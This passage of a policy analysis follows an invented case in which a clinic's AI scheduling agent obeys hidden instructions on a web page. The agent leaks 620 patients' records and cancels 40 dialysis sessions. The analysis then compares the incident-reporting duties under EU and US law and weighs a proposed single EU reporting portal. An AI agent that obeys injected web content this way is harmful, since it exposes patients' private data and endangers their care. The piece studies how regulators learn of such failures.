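In an invented case, a private clinic with 200 employees manages appointments with an AI agent, a program on the clinic's computers. A vendor in the same country built the agent on another company's large general-purpose model. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions, emails the records of 620 patients to a stranger and cancels 40 dialysis sessions. Staff notice at noon and tell the vendor at noon on Tuesday. On Thursday, a patient who missed dialysis becomes seriously ill.

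If the clinic is in the EU, the rules in force in December 2026 require these notices. NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity directive, and GDPR is its data protection law.

| Due | Who tells whom | Harm covered | Duplicate? | What the recipient can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday noon (24 hours) | Clinic to the national response team or cybersecurity authority, under NIS2 | Leak and cancellations | No | The authority can give binding instructions; a response team mostly advises |
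| Wednesday noon (24 hours after the vendor learns) | Vendor to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, under the Cyber Resilience Act | The exploited flaw | Partly | Market regulators, who can get the report from the team, can require a fix or a recall |
| Thursday noon (72 hours) | Clinic to the same recipient as on Tuesday | Leak and cancellations | Yes, with more detail | As on Tuesday |
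| Thursday noon (72 hours) | Clinic to the data protection authority, under GDPR | Leak, and arguably the altered appointments | Yes | Make the clinic tell patients, or stop it from using the agent on their data |
| Friday noon (72 hours after the vendor learns) | Vendor to the same recipients as on Wednesday | The exploited flaw | Yes, with more detail | As on Wednesday |
| Without undue delay | Clinic to patients whose records leaked | Leak | No | Nothing |
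| 15 days after the model's developer connects the illness to its model | Developer to the EU's AI Office, if it signed the Code of Practice | The illness | Partly | The Commission can restrict or recall the model |
| About a month | Clinic's final report under NIS2; the vendor's is due 14 days after a fix is available | As before | Yes | As before |

The American clinic has much more time and fewer people to tell. It might have to report to CISA within 72 hours, but only once the rule for critical infrastructure takes effect and if the rule covers the clinic.

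| Due | Who tells whom | Harm covered | Duplicate? | What the recipient can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 15 after discovery, if at all | Model's developer to California's emergency office, if the illness counts as "loss of control" under SB 53 | The illness | No | Nothing; it can pass the report on |
| Often day 30 to 60, depending on the state | Clinic to patients and, in many states, the attorney general | Leak | No | An attorney general can sue |
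| Day 60 at the latest | Clinic to patients, the federal health department and local news media, under HIPAA | Leak | Yes | The department can fine the clinic or negotiate a corrective plan |

By Friday, the European clinic and its vendor have filed five reports, and four of them may have gone to the same national response team. The repeated reporting is a nuisance, but someone with power over each company learns of the failure quickly.

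In the US, no one has to report the missed dialysis to anyone with the power to order a change to the agent. The FDA wouldn't receive a report, because Congress has excluded appointment-scheduling software from the definition of a medical device. HIPAA notices cover only the leaked records. The clinic would presumably call the 40 patients, but it has no duty to tell other clinics that use the same agent. In Europe, the vendor must warn its affected users. The clinic doesn't have to ask anyone to take down the web page in either place, so another company's agent could still read it.

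Suppose the agent had canceled the dialysis by mistake, with no hidden instructions and no leak. The patient would be just as ill. The European clinic would probably still have to report under NIS2, which covers serious disruptions whatever their cause, but the American clinic would have nothing on this list to report.

### One portal or one form

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run a portal that passes each report to the right authorities. Taylor Wessing lists six sets of rules that the portal would cover, which include NIS2, GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act but not the AI Act.

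The portal isn't law yet. Parliament and the member states are still negotiating the package, with the latest activity on October 7, 2026, according to BILL's automated legislative tracker, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. National governments want a say in how the portal works, and France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden submitted a joint paper on it in March (Council of the EU, *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*, 2026). The Commission had already promised member states a formal role in its design and oversight, according to Tar and Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform* (2026).

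On Thursday, the portal would let clinic staff spend less time on forms and more on finding dialysis slots. But the vendor would still have to file its own report, and the model's developer would report somewhere else. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that the triggers and deadlines for NIS2 reports would stay the same. The portal would remove duplicate reports, but it would not find harms that currently go unreported.

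Shared intake goes further by having people report the facts first and specialists choose the label. The OECD post proposes a way to reclassify cases from safety to security, but the Jeep case needed to move from security to safety. Fiat Chrysler had treated the open port as a security matter since January 2014, and nobody outside the company had a chance to reclassify it until July 2015.

Sorting by effect would probably help the clinic most. At noon on Monday, its staff know that records have leaked and that 40 people won't get dialysis, but they may not know about the web page for days. They could immediately report the cancellations to a health regulator and the leak to a privacy regulator. The cause would still matter later, when somebody has to decide how much to publish.

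This method is harder to use before anyone is hurt, because someone has to predict the effect, and a company with something to lose may predict a mild one.

### Who is in charge?

A shared desk may leave nobody in charge. Under the EU proposal, ENISA would be a technical provider that checks the format of reports and forwards them. If several authorities receive the same report, each may assume another is handling it.

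The Jeep and pacemaker cases mostly avoided this problem. The CERT Coordination Center published a note on the Jeep flaw and referred readers to NHTSA for recall details. With the pacemakers, the response team published the technical findings, and the FDA approved the update and oversaw the recall. Several organizations could share the work because one of them clearly had authority over the product, but the American clinic's agent has no equivalent regulator.

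Sharing can also make a report less useful to a regulator. A 2015 US law encourages companies to give the government "cyber threat indicators" by limiting how officials can use them. The following year, someone asked NHTSA whether it could still act against a safety defect that a company had shared this way. NHTSA's chief counsel promised an answer in an upcoming bulletin (Hemmersbaugh, 2016, *16-002006 Cybersecurity Act of 2015*), but in that bulletin the agency left cybersecurity questions for later guidance. A shared desk would need a clear rule that reporting a problem doesn't excuse a company from having to fix the product.

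It would also need a rule for handing cases over. The first authority to receive a report could stay responsible until another accepts the case in writing, with perhaps a day to complete the handover when people's health is at risk. In the clinic's case, the response team would have until Wednesday noon to get a health regulator to take over the case of the canceled dialysis. If none did, the team would have to warn the other clinics itself.
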